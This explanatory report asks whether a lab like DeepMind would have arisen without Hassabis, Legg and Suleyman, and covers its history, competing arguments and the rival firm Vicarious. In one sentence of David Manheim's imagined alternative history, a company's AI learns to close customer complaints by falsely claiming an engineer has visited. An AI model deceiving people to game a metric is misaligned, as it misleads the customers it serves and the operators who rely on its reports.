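# Would an AGI lab like DeepMind have appeared without its 2010 founders?

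## How DeepMind was founded, funded and sold

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, an aim that most AI researchers then thought eccentric. Google bought it in January 2014. It became known to the wider public in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a later program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Since 2023 the lab has also built Gemini, Google's family of language models.

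If DeepMind's three founders had done something else in 2010, would somebody else have started a similar lab, and if so, when? This is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened without a particular person, payment or event. Any answer has to rest on indirect evidence, such as who else was trying to start such a lab at the time and what they lacked.

### The ideas behind the company

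Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A chess program only plays chess, but an AGI would also translate and learn other work that nobody had designed it for. Definitions differ slightly. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's magazine investigation of the company, describes a program that can do intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute, a platform for essays on AGI that the lab opened in September 2026, defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said that same month that it was too early to declare AGI achieved, so in his view the company has not yet done what he and his partners set it up to do.

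A neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. Training means adjusting those weights a little at a time until the network's output is close to what its builders want. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. In a network that handles pictures, the early layers come to respond to simple features like edges, and the later layers to combinations of those features, like faces.

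Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, such as the points it has just scored in a game. Over many rounds, without being told the right moves, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run, including those that bring none immediately. For a small enough game, the agent can record what it learns in a table with one entry for each action in each situation. A video game has far too many situations for a table, but a deep neural network can take its place. DeepMind specialised in this combination, called deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered network learns directly from raw input such as the pixels on a screen.

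Legg had helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s with Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur who had once employed him. Using the term then was enough to mark a researcher as a crank, and this had changed little by 2010. People who took the idea seriously met at events like the Singularity Summit, a conference for futurists who expected machines to begin improving themselves at a runaway pace. Hassabis spoke there in 2010, and Hodson describes him stalling on stage before saying "AGI". Other talks that year had titles like "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". His choice of venue is better evidence of how the field regarded AGI than one nervous pause, which is weak evidence by itself. He had a recent doctorate and published work on memory, yet he looked for AGI funding among futurists who hoped to live forever.

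### From University College London to Google

Hassabis came to AI through games. He was a junior chess master, co-designed the hit computer game *Theme Park* as a teenager, studied computer science at Cambridge and in 1998 started a games studio, Elixir, which he closed in 2005. He then turned to neuroscience, taking a doctorate at University College London (UCL) on memory and imagination. In August 2010 he told an interviewer for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI. Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis had a plan by the age of 20 and founded Elixir only to learn how to manage people. This may be true, but Matthews is a friend who was looking back after DeepMind had succeeded, when it was easy to describe a failed studio as training.

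Legg, a New Zealander, had a theoretical background. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, grew out of work with Marcus Hutter in Switzerland on mathematical models of an ideally intelligent agent. He met Hassabis in 2009 at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where both held research posts. Suleyman, the third founder, had been a friend of Hassabis since their schooldays.

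In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The notice *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), on the web forum LessWrong, lists Legg's talk as "Universal measures of intelligence" and Hassabis's as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Hassabis told the audience that researchers had so far taken two approaches to AGI. Some had tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand, and had failed. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel works by inspecting a computer's transistors. He proposed to study how the brain processes information and to build programs that use similar methods. One of his examples was how the brain seems to replay experiences during sleep and draw general lessons from them.

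The lecture had a second purpose. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year angling for an invitation to the conference so that he could get a minute with its funder, the Silicon Valley billionaire Peter Thiel. Hassabis declined to be interviewed for Hodson's article and has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular, so the motive comes from other people, most of them anonymous. DeepMind raised about £2 million at the start, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Other early backers included Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing; the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; and Elon Musk, who already ran Tesla and SpaceX.

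DeepMind dates its founding to 15 November 2010. It moved into the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Many of its early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet recruiting heavily.

In December 2013 the company published its first famous result, a program that learned to play old Atari video games from the screen alone and beat human players at several of them. On 26 January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind. By Hodson's account, Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, so the published paper cannot have started those talks, although writers often present the Atari result as the cause of the sale. Google may well have seen the work in private before it was published.

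Neither company publicly confirmed the price, and reports at the time ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Two later accounts put it near the top of that range. Hodson gives $600 million, and the Times Magazine gives £400 million, about $660 million at the January 2014 exchange rate.

For nine years DeepMind stayed largely separate from Google's own deep learning group, Google Brain. In April 2023, a few months after the rival lab OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two into Google DeepMind, which describes itself as "a single, focused team". The merger ended a years-long effort by DeepMind's executives to get more autonomy from Google.

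Hassabis was chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as part of a restructuring that followed model delays and a series of senior departures. In their staff messages in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, present it as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI and science. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who started DeepMind's deep learning team, now runs the lab. Legg is its chief AGI scientist and, since September 2026, managing editor of the DeepMind Institute. Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google at the end of 2019, and by November 2026 he was chief executive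 of Microsoft AI. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) reports his warning in that role about AI that improves AI.

### What would count as another DeepMind

DeepMind itself would not have existed without its founders, so the question is whether a similar lab would have appeared. In this report, a lab counts as DeepMind-like if it has AGI as its stated goal, learning agents as its main method, private funding that does not depend on near-term products, and a concentrated team of leading researchers.

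The stated goal excludes a corporate group that does excellent work on speech or images but has no ambition beyond them. The method excludes the two approaches that Hassabis rejected in his lecture, hand-written rules and copies of the brain's wiring. The condition on money excludes university departments, which depend on grants and teaching, and ordinary start-ups, which have to sell something before their money runs out. DeepMind's investors were patient, but they were not donors, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games. The condition on staff excludes lone theorists and small groups of enthusiasts, who were fairly common in AGI. Hodson thinks that hiring the best people early may have been DeepMind's greatest accomplishment. By the time The Times Magazine profiled the company, some years after the sale, it had 700 employees, 400 of them with doctorates.

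DeepMind has not always met the definition. Since the merger it has had to ship products, and Pichai and Hassabis describe it as "the AI engine room of Google". The question is therefore about DeepMind as it was from 2010 to about 2023.

The answer depends a good deal on how strictly one reads the four conditions. Without the condition about money, academic groups would count as substitutes for DeepMind. Without the one about a stated goal, the research arms of the large technology companies would count. Two people who agree on every fact about 2010 could therefore still disagree about whether DeepMind was replaceable.

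The answer should also include a date. Anyone who thinks AGI is possible and valuable will grant that somebody would have tried to build it eventually. The pull-forward, or how much earlier something happened than it otherwise would have, is hard to estimate. Without the founders, the delay would have been two years if a substitute lab had opened in 2012 and ten years if it had opened in 2020. Both cases count as a "yes", though the histories would be very different.

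The obvious candidate for a substitute is OpenAI, which opened in San Francisco in December 2015 and met all four conditions from the start. But Google had bought DeepMind almost two years earlier, in January 2014, and OpenAI's founders knew about the purchase. If they acted because of DeepMind, we can learn little from OpenAI about a world without DeepMind. The same concern applies to every AGI lab founded after the purchase, which is why the years before it matter so much.

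### Removing the founders, the investors or the sale

One can imagine DeepMind's history without its founders, without its early investors or without Google's purchase, in each case keeping everything earlier the same. These scenarios are easy to confuse, but they may lead to different conclusions. For example, people willing to stake a career on AGI may have been scarce while money was plentiful, or the reverse.

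Removing the founders changes the most. If Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had never joined forces, the researchers they later hired and the investors would still have been around, but without the people who gathered them in one place under one aim. It also matters whether one removes all three founders or only one, since Legg was committed to AGI before he met Hassabis and might have found another partner. The sources help least with this question. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of the company told through Hassabis, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, and also on critics and rivals, including Suleyman, from whom he is now estranged. Such a book can establish what the founders did, but it is a poorer guide to whether anyone else would have done it. A biography tends to make its subject look necessary because the people who might have filled the gap never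 had to, and so do not appear in it.

Without the early investors, the founders would still have been there, looking for money. The question is then how replaceable those investors were, meaning how much of the same money others would have supplied in their place. Hassabis spent a year trying to reach Thiel. Someone that persistent would probably have gone on to approach other investors, but people with many options do not usually spend a year on one, so he may have had few alternatives. The company might also have started anyway, but smaller and later, perhaps making games to cover its costs.

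DeepMind already had its team and had published the Atari result when Google bought it in January 2014, so the lab did not depend on the sale to exist. Without Google, it might have stayed independent or gone to another buyer; Facebook and Musk had both shown interest. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and no need to sell, while others say it needed a rich backer to pay for staff and computing power. Both may be right, if it had enough money to continue as it was but not to become the company Hassabis wanted. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million overall, and a games business would have had to do extraordinarily well to cover that. Without the sale, the lab would probably have been smaller, and other companies and researchers would have missed whatever they learned from seeing Google pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a firm with no products.

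## The main answers and the arguments for them

People tend to give one of three answers to whether a lab like DeepMind would have appeared without Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman. Some think the lab depended on its founders, and that nobody else would have built one like it for many years. Others think something similar was coming anyway, because computers were getting cheaper and the potential rewards were so large. A few think companies would have built powerful AI anyway, but as a business tool rather than in pursuit of AGI. Someone can hold one of these views about 2010 and another about 2022, as Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, more or less does.

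### The lab depended on its founders

Hassabis remembers the field as empty when DeepMind started. He told Axios in October 2024 that "nobody was working on it, really" (*DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*). *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he told a London audience he knew DeepMind would have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years". Legg remembers general AI as "eye-rolling territory" when DeepMind started.

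Hassabis's claim that nobody was working on "it" is nearly right if he meant AGI, but wrong if he meant neural networks, which Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal had worked on for decades. Mallaby told Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #41*, that in 2010 all the world's strong believers in AI would have fitted into one conference in San Francisco. Hassabis met his main investor among this small group. The most plausible version of his claim is that in 2010 no well-funded group of leading researchers had AGI as its stated goal.

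Hassabis's remark about having the field to himself for four or five years is more ambiguous than it looks. He was explaining why he had stayed in London, where American companies were overlooking good people, so "the field" may partly mean the recruits. The remark also suggests that he expected competitors after about five years, and OpenAI opened almost exactly five years after November 2010. He said this in 2026, when he knew how things had turned out. But his words, taken at face value, fit the view that a similar lab would have appeared about five years later at least as well as they fit the view that nobody else would ever have tried.

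Founders also gain from this story, because the emptier the field was, the more foresight they showed and the better their claim to have started the modern AI industry. That is a reason to look for rivals they may have forgotten or never heard of, though not to think they are lying. The poor reputation of the term AGI in those years supports their story.

A better argument that the founders mattered is based on what each of them contributed and how hard it would have been to find the same things elsewhere.

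Legg contributed the aim of building AGI and an argument that it was within reach. Mallaby traces the company to a lecture that Legg gave in 2009. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he tells Ferriss (2026) that Legg predicted superintelligence around 2030 because algorithms were improving, the internet was filling with data and computers were getting faster. By Mallaby's account, Legg also warned that it might threaten humanity. *Book Review*, a blog essay on Mallaby's history, says Legg was Hassabis's link to a circle that included Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting the singularity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hassabis went to that circle's Singularity Summit to find Thiel.

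Legg thought that AGI could be built in a university, but Hassabis insisted on a company. Their disagreement matters to the counterfactual because a Legg who had never met Hassabis might well have found another partner and started an academic group. That group would have had the right goal, and perhaps the right method, but it would have depended on grants awarded by the same researchers who dismissed AGI. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university, and founded a company only because that wasn't possible.

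Axios reports that Hassabis's own professors were sceptical about his interest in AI, especially about pursuing it in the private sector, but he says he never cared.

In UX Magazine's *Inside the Infinity Machine*, Mallaby argues that Hassabis also stood out because he was early and was both an outstanding scientist and an outstanding entrepreneur. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were outstanding only as scientists, and people like Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, only as entrepreneurs. As a Cambridge undergraduate in the mid-1990s, when his courses mostly taught AI as formal logic, Hassabis decided that logic could not be the whole answer, because people often speak ungrammatically and still understand one another. He concluded that a thinking machine would have to learn from examples.

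Hassabis was also persuasive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalls that colleagues at Elixir, the games studio, nicknamed him "the Jedi". When a demonstration of their game crashed at the industry's biggest festival, he told such a good story about it that the game got its funding anyway. Mallaby thinks the studio failed because Hassabis was too ambitious and demanded more from his engineers than they could deliver. Elixir's record alone might reasonably have put off an investor, but his persuasiveness was useful at DeepMind, which had to recruit scientists to a project most of their colleagues thought absurd.

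Suleyman's part is the hardest to assess. He had no doctorate or technical background. He had dropped out of Oxford and set up a telephone helpline for young British Muslims, so he knew how to build an organisation from nothing. At DeepMind he later ran the division that looked for practical uses for its research. Companies can usually hire a capable organiser, but they may find it harder to hire one who will work for years on something most people laugh at.

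The argument that the founders mattered is that few people had all the traits needed to start such a lab. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in 2010 had the scientific ability to lead one, that one in fifty of them took AGI seriously, and that one in twenty of those could also run a company and raise money for it. The expected number of suitable people is 1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20, which is one. With two or three further requirements, such as living near talented people whom no one had yet hired, the number falls well below one, and DeepMind's existence begins to look like luck.

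This way of counting has two weaknesses. It treats the traits as independent, but someone bold enough to say "AGI" in public may also be more likely than most to start a company. It also assumes that one person must have all the traits, although at DeepMind they were split among three founders. If founders can find each other, as Hassabis and Legg did over lunch at a research unit, the rare traits only need to exist among people in the same city.

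Supporters of the founders can add that the lab also had to survive its early years. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis describes how close the company came to failing. Its first program had to learn Pong, a simple bat-and-ball video game, from about 20,000 pixels on the screen. For somewhere between two and six months (he is no longer sure), it lost every game 21–0 to the built-in opponent. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and Hassabis began to wonder whether they had started ten or even twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, then several, and then whole games. Founders with less conviction might have turned to something easier to sell, and it is not obvious that historical forces would have produced a replacement.

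Later Hassabis used his position to choose what DeepMind worked on. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that two years into the protein project, DeepMind had the best prediction system in the world, and the head of the team wanted to declare victory because he thought much greater accuracy was impossible. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings to judge whether they were still producing ideas. He decided that they were, put someone else in charge and kept the project going until 2020, when the system worked. A company with a normal interest in revenue might easily have stopped once it had the world's best system.

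Even some of Hassabis's detractors grant him this kind of importance. An article in The Critic dismisses DeepMind's best-known results as "eye-catching showcase demonstrations", but still explains the 2014 sale by saying that "Google was buying the man". The phrase overstates the point, since Google also got a team of researchers it would have struggled to hire one at a time, but a writer this critical of DeepMind had no motive to flatter Hassabis.

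All of this shows that the founders caused DeepMind, which nobody doubts, but not that they were necessary for a lab of that type. A striker who scores a goal has caused it, even if a team-mate behind him was ready to tap the ball in. Hassabis told Axios that he was "going to do this no matter what", and he told the Stanford audience that if DeepMind had not worked out he would have pursued AI "in academia or wherever". We can infer from these remarks that Hassabis would have been hard to stop, but not whether someone else would have started a similar lab without him.

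### Something similar was coming anyway

The opposite view emphasizes the conditions of the time rather than particular people. By 2010, video-game hardware makers had spent years improving the graphics chip, which draws a scene by doing many simple calculations at once. The weighted sums inside a neural network are the same kind of work, so these chips suited neural networks very well. Gamers had paid for the chips' development, and a researcher with a few hundred dollars could now buy computing power that had recently required a much more expensive machine.

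The result came in the autumn of 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, had trained it for about a week on two gaming cards. Each program in the contest makes five guesses per picture and fails if the right category is not among them. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the pictures, and the next best entry failed on 26.2%. Within a couple of years most of the field had switched to deep learning.

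AlexNet is unusually good evidence on this question because DeepMind had nothing to do with it. Nobody needed to believe in AGI to see AlexNet's value. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu had enormous incomes, in most cases from advertising, and they had photographs to sort, speech to transcribe and advertisements to place. Google had already started Google Brain in 2011, and Facebook hired LeCun to run a new research laboratory in December 2013, a few weeks before Google bought DeepMind.

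From there, a lab like DeepMind seems only a few steps away. Once deep learning works, researchers become more ambitious, and companies compete to hire the best of them. Some of those researchers realize they could raise money for their own labs, and eventually one of these labs announces that it is building general intelligence. The early steps happened, or were clearly beginning to happen, without DeepMind's founders. The last step is less certain, because a researcher can have an ambitious, well-paid career without ever mentioning AGI.

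Legg's 2009 lecture also supports this argument, which somewhat weakens it as evidence that he was exceptional. He extrapolated from three trends (algorithms, data and computing power) that anybody could look up, and Kurzweil had been publishing charts of one of them for years. If the trends were public, other people were going to notice them. But they had been public for some time, and very few of the people who noticed them had started a lab.

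William Kiely, who took up the question after reading Mallaby's book, argues that competition would probably have produced a company like OpenAI anyway, though perhaps at a different time and perhaps with a different pitch to its billionaire backers. He gives three premises. AI was going to be enormously important whether or not people had noticed. In a market economy, several firms would eventually compete to build more and more powerful versions of it. And because people like to think well of themselves, each new competitor would have found a virtuous reason for joining in, such as keeping a monopolist from getting all the power.

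Kiely's third premise is the most interesting, because it explains why the high-minded language of the AI labs is weak evidence that high-minded founders were necessary. But his argument is about the competitors that DeepMind would have attracted, so it assumes that a first lab already exists. Applying it to DeepMind itself requires explaining why a market would produce that first lab when there was no product, no rival and no proof that AGI could be built. Firms are much less reliable at starting a race that may take twenty years than at entering one that somebody else has started. Kiely himself says that the race looks like the default path "in retrospect", and that qualification matters because most things that have happened look inevitable afterward.

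Mallaby also leans towards seeing the race as inevitable, though not its beginning. In his conversation with Pethokoukis, he says that once AI started to work there were bound to be several rival attempts to build it, "because humans are tribal and disputatious and jealous". He adds that the others would hardly slow down if Hassabis closed Google DeepMind tomorrow. But he says that "the agency of the individual was quite strong until 2022", when ChatGPT forced everyone to build a competitor. Before then, Hassabis could spend four years on proteins because he wanted to.

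Mallaby puts the turning point at 2022 because he is asking when the leader of a lab lost the freedom to choose his own projects. Someone impressed by AlexNet would put it ten years earlier, but they are asking when a newcomer would have had good reason to open a lab. A newcomer could have had good reason by 2013 even if Hassabis was still free to choose his projects in 2019.

An older theory behind these arguments holds that when a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued for it in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery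 is the normal case and that many apparently single discoveries had a second researcher who gave up after hearing that somebody else had got there first.

Merton's hidden second researcher is a real problem for anyone who cites the lack of similar labs as evidence that DeepMind depended on its founders. Someone who might have started a similar company in 2012 could have joined DeepMind instead. Historians would then count that person as a DeepMind recruit and underestimate how many people might have founded such a lab.

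How inevitable a discovery was depends on how many other people would have made it. Suppose that over some period an average of λ other people would have made the same discovery. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 95% when λ is 3, 63% when λ is 1, and 18% when λ is 0.2. (The historian Derek de Solla Price used the same distribution, the Poisson, in the 1960s to model how often discoveries coincide.) Calculus was therefore nearly inevitable if many mathematicians were working on the same problems, but much less so if only two were.

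In these terms, people who credit the founders think λ for a DeepMind-like lab was well below 1 for most of the decade after 2010. People who think such a lab would have appeared anyway believe λ was small in 2010 but rose quickly after AlexNet. The two sides could therefore agree on the value of λ in 2010 but give very different values for 2014.

The theory of multiple discovery also fits discoveries better than it fits organisations. Oxygen is the same gas whoever finds it, and Darwin and Wallace could both arrive at natural selection because it was there to be found. Two founders of AI companies can choose different aims and different ways of funding them. One person can make a discovery alone, while a lab needs money, staff and a plan in the same place at the same time. Labs also hinder each other in a way that discoverers do not, because a researcher who joins one cannot join the other.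 It is therefore consistent to think that someone was bound to develop deep reinforcement learning but that DeepMind was not bound to exist.

### Companies would have built AI without aiming at AGI

David Manheim, who works on AI policy and risk, has imagined in some detail a world in which the technology was developed but no lab like DeepMind appeared. He was responding to people who blame Yudkowsky, and the effective altruism movement around him, for starting the AI race by persuading the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI that AGI was possible. These critics tend to assume that the world would otherwise have had more time. Manheim thinks AI development might have started more quietly but ended worse.

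In his alternative history, Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and no prominent scientist worries about AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. AlexNet still happens. Companies still buy graphics chips and rebuild their data centres to hold them, but years later than they really did, because nobody is promising investors a revolution. Google Brain, Microsoft and a handful of Chinese labs do most of the research.

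Reinforcement learning would suffer most, because it would lack the prestige DeepMind gave it. It would become a tool for routing traffic and running advertising auctions, and there would be no televised Go matches against a machine. Through 2020, few researchers would work on games, and programs would improve only slowly at Atari. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would still appear, because engineers would want better machine translation and it would run efficiently on their chips. But nobody would call the results "general" or make the models much larger just to see what would happen.

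Language models therefore arrive as a dull new feature of cloud computing. Manheim calls one of them "text-parrot beta". Around 2025 they take over a lot of back-office work, such as help desks and procurement emails, without years of hype. The vendors spend little on training models to behave well, because it is expensive and they regard bad behaviour as the customer's problem. When a telephone company's system learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited, the company apologises and installs better monitoring, and nobody calls for a pause.

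In Manheim's scenario, hobbyists are then the first to train much larger models, using stolen data, and they see a big improvement. They cannot afford to go further, so the large firms quietly copy the idea. By then chips are better and more plentiful, and the same money buys far more computing power than it would have some years earlier. People in the field call this a hardware overhang, meaning that cheap computing power is available but not yet used for AI, so a late starter can advance very quickly. By the start of 2027, companies are spending billions of dollars on models and immediately using them in their own businesses. This world roughly catches up with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, after what Manheim calls "a slower ramp but a far more explosive ending", but it has had far less practice at making AI safe.

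Manheim says that "none of this is evidence" and that he is telling a story. He offers it as a caution against the opposite story, which he considers just as fictional, that removing the early AGI enthusiasts would simply have delayed progress. It works well as a caution because it shows that anyone who claims DeepMind sped up progress by some number of years has to say which technologies they mean. In his story, the arrival dates of business software, game-playing programs and giant language models all shift by different amounts, and the delay may shrink as the late starters catch up.

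A weakness of Manheim's story, however, is that it removes a whole intellectual movement and three major labs at once. Even if he is right about the result, we cannot tell how much of it comes from DeepMind's absence. If only DeepMind were missing, there might still have been Yudkowsky, Musk and some version of OpenAI.

The fast ending also depends on an extra assumption. Slower investment in AI should weaken demand for AI chips, so fewer would be made and less money would go into improving them. Manheim avoids this problem by supposing that ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology widely under pressure from European regulators during the pandemic. That did not happen, and there is no particular reason to think DeepMind's absence would have caused it. Without that licensing, some overhang would remain, because gamers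 and cryptocurrency miners would still have bought chips, but AI would presumably catch up more slowly.

DeepMind's own record casts doubt on a further assumption, that people will try very large models only if they are aiming at general intelligence. According to Mallaby in UX Magazine, Hassabis thought little of OpenAI's first two GPT language models, in 2018 and 2019, because he doubted that a machine could become intelligent from text alone, without experience of the physical world. He changed his mind only with GPT-3 in 2020. DeepMind had plenty of money and was aiming at general intelligence, yet it at first passed over the approach that later took over the field. OpenAI had the same aim and pursued that approach. The aim may make large bets more likely, but it does not determine which bets a lab makes. A translation team that kept getting better results from bigger models might also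 have ended up building very large ones, for commercial reasons.

Manheim seems most persuasive on motives. The big companies' interest in deep learning before 2014 is well documented, and most of it concerned products. These firms funded plenty of deep learning with advertising revenue but saw no reason to talk about general intelligence. Their interest is at least as good evidence for his view as for the view that something like DeepMind was coming anyway, which it is often used to support.

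### The facts that separate them

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and most of these are facts about a short period, from roughly 2009 to 2015.

- **How many other people were trying to build AGI before the purchase, and what did they lack?** The case for the founders needs them to be few, or a long way from succeeding. If several groups lacked only one thing, such as money, the case is much weaker.
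- **Would someone else have combined deep learning with reinforcement learning?** Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that this combination was DeepMind's "secret sauce" from 2012. If others were close to it, the method at least was on its way. Manheim's story needs them to be slow.
- **Could the early money have come from somebody else?** Mallaby says there was "no plan B" if Thiel refused. Anyone who thinks the lab was inevitable has to find another backer, or explain how it could have started without one.
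- **Did Google's purchase change what large companies wanted?** If they were already moving towards AGI, Manheim is wrong about their motives. If the purchase moved them, his quiet world becomes more believable.
- **Did DeepMind cause OpenAI?** If OpenAI's founders would have opened a similar lab anyway, then a substitute existed by 2015 and the founders of DeepMind were worth about five years at most.
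- **Does a late start stay late?** Kiely and Manheim both allow for a delay. Manheim also thinks that cheaper hardware would have made up much of the lost time, in which case even a large delay in founding the first lab might have made only a small difference to when powerful AI arrived.

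## Who else was trying to build general AI before 2014

In 2010, the year DeepMind began, D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George started Vicarious in California, with much the same aim and some of the same backers. Vicarious was the closest equivalent to DeepMind, and its existence means that DeepMind was less alone in the field than Hassabis remembers. A few older ventures also wanted to build general intelligence, and Google had a neural network group from early 2011. All of them lacked something that DeepMind had, and we can learn more about a world without DeepMind's founders from what they lacked than from how many there were.

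### Vicarious

Phoenix had run a small company that analysed touchscreen data. He then became entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, which gave him a place to work while he looked for a company to start. He was therefore already inside Thiel's firm when he came to AGI, whereas Hassabis spent a year trying to get a minute with Thiel. George had been chief technology officer of Numenta, an earlier attempt to build software based on the principles of the brain.

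Vicarious was fairly open about trying to build AGI, though it did not always use the term. In a press release, Good Ventures (2012), an investment firm set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, described Vicarious as building software that "can think and learn like a human". A LessWrong user posted the news under the title *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, using an older name for much the same goal. Fifty Years, the investment firm that Phoenix later joined, says Phoenix founded Vicarious to build AGI at a time when "no one was funding AI companies".

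Hassabis tells almost the same story about the same year. Yet Vicarious launched in February 2011 with money from Founders Fund, Moskovitz and several other technology investors, so some people were funding AI companies, and one of them was also DeepMind's largest early backer. Both founders may be sincere, and each may have noticed the investors who turned him down more than the other company raising the same kind of money 5,000 miles away.

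The two companies were not independent, though, because both had backing from Thiel, who had been paying for conferences and research on AGI for some years. Without his interest in the subject, both might have struggled. They are good evidence that people other than DeepMind's three founders were prepared to start an AGI company, but weaker evidence that such companies would have appeared without Thiel as a funder.

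Vicarious kept raising money for several years. Founders Fund had led its first institutional round, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012), and Good Ventures led the next, worth $15 million, in August 2012. George said at the time that products were still several years off, according to Xconomy's *Vicarious Receives $15,000,000 Series A Round*, so the investors knew they were funding research. The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) reports that Vicarious raised another $40 million in March 2014, some of it from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mangalindan's *In development* (2015) puts the total at $70 million by January 2015. It had reached $138 million by 2017.

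Only Vicarious's first two funding rounds are clear evidence of what might have happened without DeepMind's founders. The $40 million round came two months after Google bought DeepMind, when investors had just learned what an AGI company without products might sell for. But by the summer of 2012, Vicarious had already raised several times the roughly £2 million that DeepMind started with.

Vicarious spent the money on a different method. Its main project was the Recursive Cortical Network, a program for interpreting images. Most deep networks that recognise images learn to go straight from the pixels to a label, such as "cat". The Recursive Cortical Network is a generative model, meaning it describes how an image could have been produced, and it interprets an image by searching for the objects that would best explain it.

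*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes how the part of the model that handles outlines is built. The lowest layer consists of features, each representing a short piece of edge. A pool groups slightly moved, resized or rotated versions of the same piece and treats them as interchangeable, so a letter A can lean or stretch and still count as an A. Connections between neighbouring pools keep the chosen pieces aligned so that the letter doesn't stretch until it falls apart. Layers of features and pools alternate up to whole objects. A separate part of the model fills in surface colour and texture.

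The designers copied human vision in separating outline from surface. People recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one, and George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) use that example in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* to explain the company's strategy. They argue that no learning method is efficient at every problem, because a method learns quickly only if it starts with suitable assumptions. The brain's assumptions evidently suit the things people are good at, and Vicarious wanted to find those assumptions and build them into its systems. The three researchers thought a deep network trained for one task was more like a frog, which is exceptional at catching flies.

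This sounds close to what Hassabis proposed at the Singularity Summit, and the two companies began from the same hunch about the brain, but they differed over how much structure to build in. DeepMind borrowed general ways of learning and let a large network find the structure, while Vicarious designed much of it by hand and openly presented this as a departure from deep learning.

For a while, Vicarious's and DeepMind's results looked comparable. In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to check that visitors are human. DeepMind's Atari result followed in December. DeepMind published a paper, but Vicarious did not disclose its method for four years. Luis von Ahn, one of the inventors of the CAPTCHA, said he saw such announcements every few months and had counted about fifty since 2003.

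Vicarious finally published the details in the journal *Science* in October 2017. According to the company's *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), a single version of the program solved 66.6% of the puzzles in Google's reCAPTCHA and 57.1% of PayPal's. A success rate of 1% is enough to make such a test useless. The *Science* paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, also reports that the program beat deep networks at reading text in photographs using 300 times less training data.

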